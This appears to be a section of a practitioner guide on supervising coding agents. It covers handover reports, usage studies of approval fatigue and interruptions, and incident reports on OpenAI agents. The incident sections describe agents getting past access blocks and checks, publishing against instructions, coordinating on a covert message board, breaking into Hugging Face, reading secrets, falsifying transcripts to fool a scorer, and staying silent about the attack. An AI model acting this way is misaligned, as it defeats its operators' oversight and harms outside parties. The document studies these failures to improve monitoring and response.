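The operator reads the handover report to decide whether to accept the work, pay for more or take over. The example below is a handover report for the overnight run, written after the budget ran out. Agents often overstate their success, so the last column shows where each entry should come from.

| Part | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End state | Out of budget. No cycle started after number 37, because $4.60 was left and a cycle plus the wrap-up can cost $5. | Harness |
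| Spending | $46.20 of $50, including $0.80 for the wrap-up. | Harness |
| Version kept | Cycle 34, at 6 minutes 12 seconds. The target of six minutes was not reached. | Harness |
| Version set aside | Cycle 37, on its own branch. It is nine seconds faster but misses three broken copies. | Harness |
| Checks run | On the restored version: three timings, all 900 tests and the twelve broken copies. | Harness |
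| Checks not run | The code-style checker, and the suite on the Windows machine. | Harness, from a fixed list |
| Changes outside the task | One edit to the deployment settings in cycle 22, still in place. It raised a memory limit for parallel tests. | Harness for the edit, agent for the reason |
| Stray processes | One test database, running since cycle 29. It is safe to stop. | Harness for the list, agent for the advice |
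| Recent progress | About one cycle in five still brought a gain. | Harness |
| Open decision | May the agent read a copy of the billing test database? | Agent |
| Conditions for resuming | Start from cycle 34, review the deployment edit and add $15. | Agent proposes, engineer decides |

Stray processes need their own row because the usual logs may miss them. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Beyond Token Budgets* that Codex's telemetry covers model requests and tool results but not disk use or the lifecycle of local processes. The harness can find stray processes by comparing those running at the end with those running at the start.

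The report should also give the total usage across all sessions, because the tool may not carry the count over. In Codex, setting a new objective resets the goal's count to zero, and resuming a session restarts the shared rollout budget.

Nuko Nova Dynamics' *Run a goal under budget*, a guide to a third-party plugin, says that after such a stop the operator can find out whether the agent was looping or had misread the task, finish the work by hand, or start a fresh goal with a higher cap if the progress looks sound. In the example, the extra $15 from a higher cap and the $3.80 left over would pay for about twelve more cycles at $1.25 each before the reserve stops the loop again. If one cycle in five still brings a gain, the chance of at least one more gain is about 93%, and the suite still has to get about twelve seconds faster.

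## Usage data, interviews and surveys on how people supervise coding agents

Handover reports, warnings and requests for access help only if the operator reads them carefully. Logs from coding tools show when people approve, interrupt and correct agents, while surveys and interviews show what people say they do and want. Few studies measure which mistakes people catch. Nearly all this evidence comes from interactive work, where a person sends a request and often waits less than a minute, so it applies only indirectly to a loop that runs overnight.

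### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's API. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share is over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

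Anthropic attributes this to people changing how they supervise, since those who turn approvals off can no longer refuse a bad action in advance and have to step in while the agent is working. That is plausible, but as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced people may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. People who dislike the tool probably also stop using it long before their 750th session. The two averages don't show that the people who turn approvals off are the ones who interrupt.

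Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their cause. These were the five most common reasons in each group:

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
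| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before an action | 11% |

In at least 14% of interruptions, the person had enough help or wanted to take over, so an interruption doesn't always mean that the agent has failed. Operators could avoid some of the agent's own stops by settling questions in advance, for example with a rule for choosing between approaches.

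These data end in early 2026, and the interruption figures cover only one company's product. Claude classified the conversations, and Anthropic's staff couldn't read them to check its classifications because of privacy rules. The sessions were also unlike a long-running coding loop. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile was only about 45 minutes in January.

### What frequent corrections can mean

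Anthropic found that Claude asked questions more often than people interrupted it, and that the difference grew with task difficulty. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which is newer and independent, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, with data up to September 2026. In its Claude Code sessions, people interrupted more often than Claude asked for clarification. They interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, while Claude stopped to ask in about 3%.

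The disagreement may come from differences in the people studied, the period, or how each team's classifier defined a request for clarification. Developers who publish their sessions are early adopters and may not resemble other users. Until someone applies one definition to both sets of logs, an operator shouldn't count on the agent to ask for clarification when it is unsure.

Interruptions are also only a small part of supervision. Baumann and colleagues found that after about 46% of prompts, people corrected or rejected the result or reported a failure once the agent had finished its turn. In an unattended loop, nobody does this between cycles, so the evaluator has to catch those problems or the next cycle will build on them.

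Developers may correct agents often because they supervise attentively or because the agents perform poorly, and the logs are consistent with both explanations. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote in *SWE-chat* ended up in the developers' commits, which suggests that much of it was unsuitable. Yet a model that rated the sessions for success gave 87.5% of them at least 50 points out of 100, so much of the correcting may have been normal refinement. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while success on their hardest tasks doubled, so better agents probably explain some of the fall. To separate the two explanations, researchers could let a copy of each interrupted run continue and check whether the interruption improved the result.

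People can evidently correct a coding agent often and still miss serious faults they aren't looking for. In 41% of the *SWE-chat* sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. People pushed back about as often in these sessions as in the others, but an automatic scanner found that their commits introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 where people and agents wrote the code together. The projects may have differed, and not all of a scanner's findings are real weaknesses.

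Knowledge of the subject seems to help when a session goes wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In these sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users and 4% of those with novices ended in success backed by evidence such as passing tests. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so the measures of expertise and success aren't fully independent. Still, the finding supports sending an alert to somebody who knows the project rather than to whoever is available.

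### Approval fatigue

Asking for permission before each action works only if people read the requests. Users accepted 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a command that lists files. To find out how much people notice, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers working in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not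 on what.

They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a separate model checks actions and blocks risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands. The published totals also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve each command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

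This is the most direct evidence on approval fatigue among these studies, because it measures what people detect rather than how careful they say they are. But it comes from the company that was about to make auto mode its default, and the testers weren't risking their own code or data. An engineer whose production database was at risk might read more closely. In its earlier account, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and called the mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

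Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constantly asking users to confirm actions doesn't lead to safe behavior. He is less convinced by Anthropic's results on prompt injection, where somebody hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, and wants more independent evidence. He also notes that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

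Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. If usage data show a rise in automatic approval after that date, the rise may reflect the new default more than growing trust.

Auto mode also changes what can hold up an overnight run. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person, and the run may wait until the engineer returns. In non-interactive mode, where nobody can answer, Claude Code ends the process. An operator who wants a handover report in that case needs a separate script to write it.

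### How many alerts one person can handle

Cursor, another coding tool, uses a similar checker called Auto-review. A small model examines actions that the tool's allowlists and sandbox don't already cover, and it can open files to check what a command would do. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. Most blocks never reach the user, because the agent gets an explanation and can try something safer. About 7% of chats have at least one interruption.

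The figure is Cursor's own and counts chats, which can be short. It also doesn't show how many dangerous actions the checker let through, and a checker that approved every action would never interrupt anyone. Interruptions become more likely as one person supervises more agents. If ten chats each have an independent 7% chance of interrupting the same person, the chance that at least one will is about 50%.

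Industrial plants have faced this problem for decades. Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a guide to alarm systems, treats an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation as very likely to be acceptable. The guide's limit applies to each person, however many machines raise the alarms, so an engineer with five coding loops needs one limit for all five. Its principle that an alarm should call for a response also supports Jarmak's advice not to interrupt people for passing runs.

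The rate itself, one alarm every ten minutes, doesn't apply to coding agents. A plant operator sits at a console during a shift, and the plant is their main task. The engineer responsible for an overnight run is asleep or working on something else, and at that rate would get 72 alarms in a twelve-hour night. Coding alerts may also require more reading, since the engineer has to work out what the agent was trying to do.

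After handling an alert, an engineer also needs time to get back to other work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption if they were fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes if they were doing architecture or security work. If an alert takes ten minutes to handle, an engineer who is fixing a bug may therefore lose 20 to 25 minutes in all. In the ImpasseBench test of reminders, including this recovery time would raise the cost of each additional repair from about $19 to between $37 and $47. An engineer who values a repair at $40 would then roughly break even.

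### Oversight before, during and after the work

The logs record when people step in, but not how they prepare or what they check afterwards. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Sixteen used agents several times a week for professional work, and twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The study can show what kinds of oversight exist, but not how common they are among developers in general.

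Developers did much of the work before the agent started. They wrote instruction files, listed things the agent must never delete, and drafted a plan with it. They also divided large tasks into small pieces they could test separately. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave the agent entirely alone, because it made a technical decision in one part of a project and contradicted that decision hours later.

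Participants rarely watched the agent while it worked. When they did look at its log or reasoning, they mostly skimmed, and they noticed trouble through indirect signs such as an unusually long run. One participant stopped the agent, rewrote the prompt and started again, having found that correcting an agent partway through seldom got it back on track. Dhanorkar and colleagues think live monitoring was rare because the tasks were small and finished quickly, and they call for research on longer tasks. Their explanation wouldn't apply to a run of several hours.

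In a later survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, 57% of 203 coding-agent users questioned in August and September 2026 said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The two findings are compatible if people glance at a run and step in when something looks odd. The survey also took place a year later, with different agents and a broader group of developers. But the 57% may overstate how closely people look, because ticking "I watch and intervene" on a form is easier than telling an interviewer what one last read in a log.

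After the work, the interviewed developers read the code changes, ran tests and sometimes had another model review the result. Reviewing was harder because they hadn't written the code. Each correction also brought another full review, since the agent might have changed something else while fixing the first problem. They relied on four shortcuts, and the other studies show how each can go wrong:

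| Shortcut | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Check the plan instead of the work | The agent followed the plan | 51% of those Wu and colleagues surveyed had stepped in because an agent changed more than requested |
| Accept passing tests as proof | The tests cover what matters | In *Done, But Still Working*, many patches that passed the agent's own tests failed hidden ones |
| Skim the code and the agent's summary | A serious fault will stand out | 51% of those Wu and colleagues surveyed found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code |
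| Trust the agent in unfamiliar territory | The agent knows more than the reviewer | The reviewer may be unable to recognize a mistake |

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit." Another ran the same prompt through two agents and trusted the answer more when both gave the same one. Agreement is some evidence, but two agents can make the same mistake, especially if both read the same misleading note in the project.

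Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can examine, which is a fair description of why people use them. In a coding loop, though, trusting the visible tests is the most dangerous shortcut, because the loop has been selecting changes that pass those tests throughout the run.

### What developers say they need

Developers mostly ask for fewer, better-timed interruptions. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. The respondents' main worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 of 21), losing their own understanding of the code (12), security weaknesses (10), and agents that work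 from outdated or wrong information (9).

In the larger survey, by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents wanted the agent to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when the instructions were ambiguous. Their most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction (65%), compared with 34% for risky commands.

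People also tend to ask for warnings about problems they have noticed before. Among those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when usage exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others. An operator who has never discovered a weakened test may not ask for the alert that would reveal one. Preferences are therefore a good guide to when people want to hear from an agent, but they don't cover everything people need to see.

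People's reports of their own care are an even weaker guide to what they would catch. In the survey, 52% of respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a secret file, without looking closely. The figure for the other respondents was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Frequent approval without close review was more common among people aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who reported no such awareness (43%). This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, a possible explanation because heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more.

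Survey respondents who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. The survey can't show that reading changes makes people careful, since careful people may do both. Still, an alert that shows the operator three changed lines gives them something more definite to judge than a bare request for approval.

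These are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers discarded most of the 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, completed too quickly or otherwise unreliable, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The comparison between code review and approval is more reliable because the same people answered both questions.

### Losing track of the code

Operators need to understand the code for oversight as well as for later maintenance, because someone who no longer knows how a program fits together can't easily tell whether an unexpected change is a mistake. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted to change a font size and first had to spend quite a while working out the agent's code. Another read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues relied on that developer to explain in meetings exactly what the code did.

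In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep pace with agents, and 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. Although 83% said that agents reduced their workload, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 58% said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. An overnight loop can produce dozens of such changes before anyone looks at them.

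Respondents still said they would give agents more autonomy under the right conditions. They wanted reliable work above all, but more than half of the answers also mentioned wanting limits on what an agent could do, a clear view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its actions. However, only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Hedwig and the decision to interrupt

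Hedwig is an experimental coding agent that tries to learn when a particular developer wants to hear from it. It first checks each proposed action against firm rules, such as never writing to the production settings. If no rule decides the matter, it calculates a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is a weighted sum of 13 features of the action, including the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. The weights shift a little after every decision. Repeated approvals of changes to one file raise the score for similar changes to that file, and refusals lower it.

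The score determines how much the developer sees. In the published demonstration, actions above 0.90 went ahead and appeared only in the end-of-session summary. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also went ahead, but with a short note for the developer to inspect afterwards. Those below 0.20 paused the work. The agent could also pause on its own if it was unsure, and the summary counted these pauses separately so the developer could tell whether strict settings or the agent's uncertainty had caused a pause.

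The middle group is the most useful idea for an unattended run, because many events are worth reviewing in the morning but don't justify a phone call at night. In the overnight example, an edit to the deployment settings could go into that group, while an edit to the timing script would pause the run.

Shukla and colleagues say they did no formal user study. They tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. Claude Opus 4.7 decided which of 11 changes each developer would want to approve. For comparison, they gave Claude Code a written list of the same preferences.

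| | Cautious developer, 4 check-ins needed | Permissive developer, none needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 6 check-ins, including all 4 needed | 4 check-ins |
| Claude Code with written preferences | 2 check-ins, both needed | No check-ins |

Hedwig missed no changes but interrupted more than necessary, while Claude Code did the reverse. The comparison used one run per condition and no real developers, so the numbers only illustrate the tradeoff between missed changes and needless interruptions. Shukla and colleagues prefer needless interruptions, which they estimate take about two seconds each. That estimate may be right for someone already at the keyboard, but it is far too low for an engineer who has to wake up.

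In the test, Hedwig inferred that a developer wanted fewer check-ins once the approval rate reached 90%. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, and the study with 1,053 testers suggests that many do so without reading them. A tool that learned from those approvals would mistake fatigue for trust and request approval even less often. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might correct for this, but nobody has tested whether it does. A safer design would learn from decisions that turned out well, for example by checking whether approved changes later passed a held-out test.

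### Vibe-GUIDE and the map of a project

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) addresses the loss of understanding by showing a map of the project beside the conversation with the agent. The map is organized by what the software does instead of by file. A model reads the project and draws at most eight boxes, each for one function, with labeled arrows between them. Boxes blink while the agent reads or edits the files behind them, and boxes whose files it has changed stay highlighted until the developer's next request. Clicking a box shows more detail.

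The researchers tested it in a randomized trial with 16 people. Half used the map and half used the same tool without it. Each person had 15 minutes per task for three tasks that built on one another, then answered questions about the program.

The map made almost no difference to the main result. Participants' median score for understanding the features they had built was 6.0 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it. The chance that a randomly chosen map user outscored somebody without the map, minus the chance of the reverse, was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.49 to 0.53). A trial this small could have missed a substantial benefit or harm. Everybody passed all the tests, but both groups scored low on understanding, which suggests that people can finish a task with an agent while understanding little of the result.

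The two groups may have understood different things about the program. Both earned 44 points on these questions, but map users earned 37 of them for knowing how parts of the program related, compared with 27 in the other group. People without the map did better at naming exact locations in the code. They also slowed down more on the later tasks, by a median of 4.5 minutes compared with 0.4 for map users. Chou and colleagues treat that difference as exploratory because they hadn't planned to look for it. If it holds up, the map would suit an operator returning to a project in the morning, who can search for a location but has to reconstruct the relationships.

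The map was less successful at getting people to check the agent's work. It displayed changed boxes after 19 requests, and participants followed up on an affected part after nine of them. Median trust in the agent was slightly lower with the map (17 out of 20, compared with 18), and nobody in that group would have unconditionally let the agent make such changes to a personal project. Even so, all eight admitted accepting some of the changes in the study without really checking them. The passing visible tests gave them an easy reason to move on. When they wanted to verify something, they looked for the exact code changes or for tests that the agent couldn't see.

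An overnight version of the map would have to gather every change since the operator last looked and link each one to its cycle, the edited lines and the held-out result. A sleeping operator would miss the blinking boxes, and highlights that disappear at the next request would show only the latest cycle.

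## Incident reports on warnings and stopped runs

In two incidents at OpenAI in 2026, models worked around restrictions that the company had placed on them. People there saw signs of trouble while the models were still working, which makes these incidents harder to explain than a warning missed because the operator was asleep. In the more serious case, the work continued for weeks.

### A model that kept trying

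OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. After testing the model, OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company. The model then took unwanted actions that the tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often looked for a way past it. OpenAI doesn't say who noticed the problem or how quickly the pause followed.

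In one failure, a model received conflicting instructions while working on a public benchmark for training a small language model. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark told participants to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a way past the block on outside access, and published its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the idea, and six later record-setting entries cited it. A warning during that hour could have kept the results private, but stopping the run after publication was too late.

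In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was meant to solve itself. An automatic check blocked the attempt, but the model worked around it and said so in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning. The check examined only single actions, not the full trajectory that contained the evidence.

### Reading the whole trajectory

Checking each action separately can miss a problem even if every judgment is correct, because a long run can combine acceptable steps into an outcome nobody would approve. Suppose the agent in the overnight run moves the slow checks from 60 tests into a shared file in cycle 8. In cycle 15 it adds a setting that can skip them, and in cycle 21 it switches the setting on. The first two changes are ordinary tidying, and the third is a one-line edit. After all three, 900 tests pass, but 60 of them check almost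 nothing.

OpenAI's new monitor checks the whole trajectory as it grows for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made long sessions and the monitor's interventions easier for users to inspect.

A false alarm in this system causes a delay and takes some of the user's attention, whereas a false alarm from Liang and colleagues' monitor ended the run. However, the person who decides whether the alarm was false is also waiting for the result, and approval fatigue may affect that decision too.

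Reading everything can also be expensive. If a run adds L tokens between checks and the monitor rereads the full record each time, n checks require it to read

L × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. With 10,000 new tokens per check and 100 checks, that is about 50 million tokens, compared with 1 million if the monitor reads only what is new. A running summary would cost less but might omit the early step that explains a later one. OpenAI doesn't report what its monitor costs or whether it takes such shortcuts.

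The company also found that its models' recall of instructions declined over long runs, and that training them to improve it kept them behaving as intended for longer. A loop like Huntley's may reduce this problem because it starts each cycle with the same prompt.

### What the replay test measured

OpenAI tested the safeguards by recreating a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved and running the model again with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. It did not report the number of sessions or a detection rate.

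Even a detection rate would need careful interpretation, because the model doesn't always repeat an unwanted action on a second run, partly by chance and partly because the recreated environment is imperfect. A session without an alarm may therefore have contained nothing to catch. All the sessions came from known failures, so the test couldn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work. OpenAI describes its first version as deliberately conservative and says it is still reducing unnecessary interruptions, but it doesn't say how many there are.

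The label "low-severity" is also questionable. In one missed case, the model had many stuck processes and issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. In another, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees. Neither seems to have done much harm, but in the first case that was partly luck, and an operator would probably want to know about both.

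OpenAI restored limited access after the test and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is encouraging, but the company was relying largely on the new monitoring to detect circumvention.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

On 20 July, the day OpenAI published that post, its security staff connected the company's agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes what happened, and a longer technical report appeared with it on 26 August.

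The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it intended the agents to work separately and without the internet. Instead, they used a shared internal service as a message board, reached the internet, and broke into systems at both companies. Although these were tests rather than ordinary coding loops, the agents were also pursuing a score over long runs without a person approving each step.

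The table combines OpenAI's two accounts. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training used a message board and reached the internet | An internal team saw examples of both |
| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
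| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service | Responders found on 5 July that someone had taken control of the service, then rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Evaluations resumed | OpenAI had closed the known weaknesses |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and built a new message board | OpenAI's accounts mention no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before anyone had linked it to OpenAI |
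| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

OpenAI's shorter post omits the 27 June alert, so anyone who reads only that version would think the first security response came on 5 July. The technical report includes the alert, and *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) features it prominently. The alert came two weeks before the first confirmed intrusion at Hugging Face and was probably the clearest missed chance to stop.

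### Why the early signs didn't reach the people in charge

By 5 July, two groups inside OpenAI had come across the message board: the team that saw it in late May and the responders who investigated on 27 June. But OpenAI writes in the technical report that the leaders of the July response did not know that the board existed or how much the communication between agents mattered.

The way OpenAI sorted its problems is part of the explanation. The company acknowledges that such behavior doesn't fit neatly into either safety or security, and that recognizing it may take several specialist teams. Security responders found a compromised service and repaired it, which was reasonable. Someone who also knew about the May observations might have asked why agents with separate tasks were exchanging messages at all.

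Rebuilding the service also cleared the message board, which removed a clue. Evaluations resumed on 7 July with agents that had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. Within about a day, the agents had found other ways to get both. The restart seems to have depended on closing known weaknesses, and no one seems to have settled whether the agents would look for new ones.

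OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. Suspicious activity may have looked normal during a test of hacking ability, but that is a guess. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the technical report contains none of the employees' reasoning. The objection is fair, because staff who lacked information would need a different rule from staff who feared delaying the test.

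*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that two employees alerted executives months before the breach. According to the article, the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Business Standard's version (2026), printed under the same title, adds that the employees' emails expressed concern about inadequate monitoring of the newest models during tests.

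This is consistent with OpenAI's account, which concerns particular signs and the leaders of one response. But it means poor communication is an incomplete explanation, because passing on a warning achieves little if the recipient puts the schedule first. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but uses "should" in the blog post of the same day.

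A small team can lose warnings in the same way when one engineer starts a loop, another answers its alert and a third restarts it in the morning. Attaching every alert to the run's record, and having whoever restarts the run read them all, would at least put the warnings in one place.

### Tasks with no safe way out

The agents had little reason to stop by themselves. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. That is 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. The figures imply that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

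(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This ratio doesn't isolate the effect of a task being impossible, because an agent that solves its task finishes early and has less time to find a message board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to join the board, and some had allowances far beyond those in its public products. Under the one-step rule for stopping, the expected damage from another cycle can rise late in a run while the chance of an honest gain falls.

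Some of the unsolved tasks may have been possible, and some that models had "solved" may have had no legitimate solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. This exceeds 22%, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer checked only the final answer and would have accepted one reached by another route.

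Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the scorer would inspect how they had found it. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, yet some agents spent days attacking Hugging Face for clues about it.

Ordinary work can also include impossible tasks. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave one to an agent in training, which had to complete a spreadsheet using linked online files but had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to get out through the shared service. Agents in the experiments on blocked runs similarly kept working after the evidence showed that they needed help.

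OpenAI is expanding training that rewards a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An operator can support this by setting a goal that allows an honest report of failure as an outcome.

### Agents that noticed and told nobody

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

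Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. None alerted a person, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." A reporting tool would give agents a way to reach someone, but these agents didn't look for one, so an operator shouldn't rely on agents to report one another.

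Wijk and colleagues also found that the transcripts weren't fully reliable, because agents had found ways to falsify command results in them to fool a scorer they imagined. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified results, all of them apparently small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but neither document reconciles them. Either way, the falsified results are another reason to keep the record of a run outside the agent's reach. A monitor could still have seen signs of the falsification, because the preparations for it were visible and the agents rarely tried to disguise their reasoning.

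AI reviewers also struggled with this material. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These reviewers wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that took time to find, and often accepted the reviewed agent's point of view. The investigators think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they couldn't have covered so much data without AI help. An operator who has a model summarize an overnight run faces the same problem on a smaller scale and should check the original record for anything that affects a decision.

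### From a warning to a stopped run

The attack on Hugging Face had largely died down before OpenAI's alert of 19 July. Early on 12 July, many of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended these agents' runs, but they don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. In neither case had someone at OpenAI understood what the agents were doing and decided to stop them.

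Responders began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work by this family of models was shut down, but six days later they found and stopped another version.

OpenAI has changed how warnings should lead to action:

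- **Coverage:** Monitors must read the reasoning and actions of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, or more so, whenever they use tools in evaluations or in training by reinforcement.
- **Paging:** The most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment.
- **The 30-minute rule:** If responders can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
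- **No answer:** OpenAI is building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to the page.
- **Authority:** Its incident plan will set out who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

The 30-minute rule reverses the default. On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would need good evidence that it was safe to continue. The change makes sense when a pause is cheap compared with the possible harm. If C is the cost of a needless pause, H is the harm that a pause would prevent, and q is the chance that the alert is real, pausing is worthwhile when

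q > C / (C + H)

Suppose pausing an overnight run for a false alarm loses $30 of useful work, and a real problem could cause $3,000 of damage. The engineer should pause if the chance of a real problem is above about 1%. If a warning is still unexplained after half an hour of looking, few people could honestly put the chance below that.

If a page at 12:03 on 19 July had led to a pause at 12:33, the pause would have come more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. This assumes that the alert counted as severe and that responders could stop the right runs at once. OpenAI is still developing a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company, so a rule to pause may currently be hard to carry out.

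OpenAI hasn't said publicly who will have the authority to stop or restart runs. A small team could sensibly let anyone watching pause a run, but allow only a named person who has read the earlier alerts and can explain what the agent was trying to do to restart it. Operators working alone have both powers and could write the conditions for restarting before the run begins, when they are less tempted to continue.

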